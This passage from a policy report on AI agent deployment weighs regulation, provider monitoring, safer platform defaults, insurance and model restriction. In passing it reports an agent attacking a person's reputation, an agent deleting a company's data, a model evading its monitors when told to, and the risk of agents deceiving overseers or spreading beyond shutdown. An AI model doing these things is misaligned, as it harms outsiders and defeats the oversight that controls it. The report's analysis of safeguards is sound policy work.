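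Competition gives firms another reason to ignore bad news. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies neglected safety because workers and customers bore much of the harm and found it hard to judge how safe each company was. These races to the bottom ended only when regulation made companies bear the cost of that harm. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* warns that self-driving companies will likewise cut corners to reach the market quickly if regulation is too weak. Firms that deploy agents face the same temptation whenever an accident would mainly hurt others.

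### What slow adoption can tell us about timing

If typical firms are waiting because they have seen serious accidents at other firms, slow adoption can be a sign of danger. Suppose 990 careful firms will start using agents only after ten permissive deployers have gone two years without a serious accident. Suppose also that those ten together average either one such accident a year or one a decade, and that we think the two rates equally likely.

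The careful firms have an 86% chance of still waiting after two years at the higher rate, and an 18% chance at the lower rate. If we find them still waiting, we should raise our probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 83%. Their slow adoption would therefore be a reason for more concern.

Real firms also wait because agents are unreliable or because reorganising takes years. If those are the main reasons, slow adoption is weak evidence that accident rates are either high or low. Nobody has measured how much of the delay comes from fear of accidents, so looking directly at accidents makes more sense than inferring their frequency from adoption figures.

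Firms can learn from other firms' accidents only if they hear about them. In Frick and Ishii's model, consumers become more confident with every month without bad news, and they are right to, because they know how often a bad product would produce public bad news. Firms watching others use AI agents don't know how often unsafe agents would produce such news. If victims don't notice the damage or companies keep it secret, firms may become more confident while the number of accidents is rising.

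Other firms may also learn the wrong lesson if the losses fall on outsiders. The pedestrian in Tempe hadn't chosen to take part in Uber's test, nor had Scott Shambaugh chosen to deal with the agent that attacked his reputation. That agent's anonymous operator suffered very little, so another hobbyist could read about the case and conclude that running an unsupervised agent is safe enough for its owner.

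Learning from others also works best when the first losses are small or reversible. PocketOS's accident did fairly little lasting damage because Railway recovered the data. If the first serious accident instead exposed millions of medical records, later precautions could prevent a repeat but couldn't make those records private again. Waiting for others to adopt agents first wouldn't protect a hospital if a supplier's agent exposed its patients' records.

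## Which safeguards reach the most permissive deployers?

A deployer who ignores other firms' accidents will probably also ignore advice on how to avoid them. A safeguard therefore reduces the risk from permissive deployers only if it works on those who would not take care on their own.

Company policies mostly don't reach the most permissive deployers, because a firm that writes rules for its agents is already thinking about the danger. Voluntary standards have the same weakness. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a nonbinding pledge by the leaders of six technology companies, under which the companies would set up oversight teams and use external auditors. If they do, their own tests may become safer, but the accord doesn't cover a startup or hobbyist who runs an agent.

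### Laws with thresholds

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is one of the strictest American laws on advanced AI. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law covers developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the heaviest duties, including a yearly independent audit, apply only to covered developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

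Only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The law leaves out almost everyone this report calls a deployer. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, defines "deploy" as making a model available to somebody else, which PocketOS did not do. The law also leaves out developers of smaller models. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly states that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that these may require further legislation.

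SB 315 reaches one group of permissive deployers, the large AI developers that test their own models. Under the engrossed text, they must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most kinds of incident qualify only if they involve a death, an injury or damage on the scale of $1 billion. OpenAI would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, only if its agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe.

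The "high-risk" duties in the European Union's AI Act depend on what an AI system is used for, so they can apply to a small firm. They would probably cover a three-person recruitment company whose agent ranks job applicants, but probably not a startup whose coding agent can delete its customers' bookings.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the law firm VdA gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The amendment also eased requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

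Neither law bases its threshold on how much access an agent has, but American states could still write a rule that does. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers only developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. It would limit what states can demand of developers but not their rules for deployers and users, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If a state required separate backups for any agent able to delete customers' data, the rule would legally apply to PocketOS. Enforcing it would be harder, since an inspector would have to find the firms that break it before their agents do damage.

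### What a model's provider can do

Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider doesn't have to search for careless customers. It can also allow some customers to do more than others.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a current example of tiered access. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI first gave full use of these abilities to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Other approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for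 Cyber*, approved organisations may not resell their access or build it into products for others.

Restricting hacking functions also limits the damage from careless customers, since an agent that can't break into other people's systems can use only what its deployer gives it. OpenAI has a more direct safeguard against carelessness, and its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. Automated checks look for unauthorised behaviour in the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop a task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be asked to review the action. If a startup has built its own agent on the model, the task stops even if nobody at the startup is watching.

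OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and that false alarms will interrupt some legitimate work. Monitoring also doesn't fix the deployer's set-up. It may catch an agent using a password it shouldn't have, but it won't move the backups to a different disk.

Tiered access also gives the least restricted models to some expert organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Applicants must prove their identity and describe authorised work, but the testing incidents of 2026 showed that well-intentioned experts can still fail to contain an agent. OpenAI advises these customers to keep agents away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, but again does not require it.

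None of these controls reaches people who run open-weight models, which are only months behind closed ones. Strict controls can also push some of the most permissive deployers to switch to open-weight models, where the provider can't reach them. Suppose permissive deployers cause one serious accident a year, 80% of them use closed models, and monitoring prevents 90% of those customers' accidents. The expected number falls to 0.28 a year. If a quarter of the closed-model customers then switch because the interruptions annoy them, it rises to 0.46.

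### Safer defaults

Platforms that host data and software can protect customers regardless of which model those customers use. For example, Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions applies to a hobbyist with an open-weight model as much as to a bank, provided both use Railway.

Making deletion recoverable by default helps careless customers most because they don't have to do anything in advance, but they still have to notice the loss before the recovery period ends. A founder who leaves an agent running over a three-day weekend could return after a 48-hour window has closed. Delaying permanent deletion also doesn't help with records that an agent has leaked or messages it has sent.

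Giving tokens narrow access by default limits the damage when one is left in a forgotten file. A narrower default would probably have saved PocketOS's data. It would help less with a founder who gives every token full authority to save time.

Requiring confirmation for destructive actions doesn't stop a deletion if the agent can confirm it itself. The platform has to send the request somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the owner's phone, and send few enough requests that the owner still reads them.

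Agent software can have safer defaults too. OpenAI is using Codex's default settings to move Daybreak customers from full access to a mode in which an automated reviewer checks actions that need elevated permissions and can block those that seem likely to be destructive. Customers can still change many such settings, so defaults help permissive deployers who don't know the risk more than those who know it and accept it.

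Governments could make some of these defaults compulsory. Britain did something similar when it banned guessable default passwords on connected devices, regulating a limited number of companies instead of trying to change the habits of millions of households. A rule that hosting companies must keep deleted data for a week would work the same way. It would add storage costs and need exceptions for people with a legal right to have their data erased promptly. It wouldn't protect someone who keeps everything on a home computer.

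### Liability and insurance in practice

Making deployers pay for the harm they cause others would remove much of the externality, but only if they have the money. Suppose a startup has $200,000 in assets, and its agent has a 1% chance each year of causing outsiders a loss of $5 million. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, but the startup can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected cost is only $2,000. It would therefore save money by skipping a $10,000-a-year precaution that removed the risk entirely, even if courts always decided correctly. Courts will sometimes make mistakes, and in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list uncertainty about who caused a harm among the limits of liability.

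Compulsory insurance could give the startup a reason to spend the $10,000 on the precaution. An insurer that had to cover the full $5 million would charge the startup at least $50,000 a year without the precaution and much less with it.

Insurers have mostly moved in the other direction. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general business liability policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. The broadest version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which normally includes defamation. A business with that exclusion might have to pay the damages itself if its agent attacked somebody's reputation, as MJ Rathbun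 did.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* attributes the exclusions to a lack of past losses to price from. It is unclear how common the exclusions are. The same article cites industry estimates that most new commercial forms include the wording. But a Verisk executive who helped write it told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting it (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the Insurance Journal article, expects some insurers to offer AI cover for an extra premium instead.

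These exclusions cover generative AI in general, and with agents they may deter the wrong deployers. A careful firm that reads its policy will have another reason to wait, but a founder who never reads it will carry on, and the victims of an accident will be less likely to receive compensation. Policies that covered agents on condition that the deployer kept separate backups would be more useful, though the most permissive deployers might not buy them unless a law or a large customer required it.

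### Stronger targets or fewer powerful models?

The safeguards so far try to change what a permissive deployer's agent does. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize resilience more, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm when it occurs. Their recommendations include early warning systems, mandatory accident reporting and incentives for defenders to use AI. Stronger defenses make a target safer regardless of who deployed the agent.

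They oppose "nonproliferation", which would limit the number of people with powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on open-weight models. Their strongest reason is that it would eventually fail. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. If a restricted model then leaked, a society that had relied on the restriction would be badly prepared. Concentrating use on a few models could also let one flaw affect everyone.

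The best argument for restricting the most capable models is that resilience has to work against every permissive deployer. If only a few organisations have a model, a government can monitor all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restriction would be appealing, and possibly necessary, if AI became a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control, and want governments to be ready to change policy.

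A simple example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 100 permissive deployers have a powerful model, and each has a 1% chance per year that its agent attacks something vital. Restricting the model reduces their number to five. Defences stop 99% of attacks if defenders have good AI tools, but only 90% if the restriction also keeps those tools from them.

| | Defences stop 99% | Defences stop 90% |
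|---|---|---|
| 100 permissive deployers have the model | 1% | 10% |
| Five permissive deployers have the model | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The percentages are the approximate annual chances of a successful attack. Restriction helps in either column as long as it lasts. The worst result comes when a restriction weakens defences and then fails, perhaps because someone releases an equally capable open-weight model.

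Developers can partly avoid this trade-off by giving defenders a powerful model first. OpenAI says in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* that it has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a European review of 27 software projects with advanced models, in which maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a $1.2 million search that prepared fixes for 948 potential flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, or about $1,270 each. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the models. The fixes also protect a hospital only once it has installed them. The Vanguard USA article adds that some security researchers complain that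 limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

How much restriction is worthwhile depends heavily on whether one permissive deployer could cause irreversible harm. In the top left of the table, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years is about 10%. That risk may be acceptable in exchange for wide access if an attack would mean a week without a booking system, since people could improve their defences afterwards. But learning from an attack might not help if it killed thousands of people or released agents that nobody could shut down.

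No publicly known accident has come close to that second kind of harm. For deleted databases and most of the break-ins so far, better defaults and stronger defences seem more useful than keeping models from the public. The case for restriction is stronger for a model whose agents could spread by themselves through well-protected systems, because a developer can't withdraw the weights after releasing them but could still release them next year. While the developer waits, though, some defenders may suffer attacks that the model would have helped them prevent.
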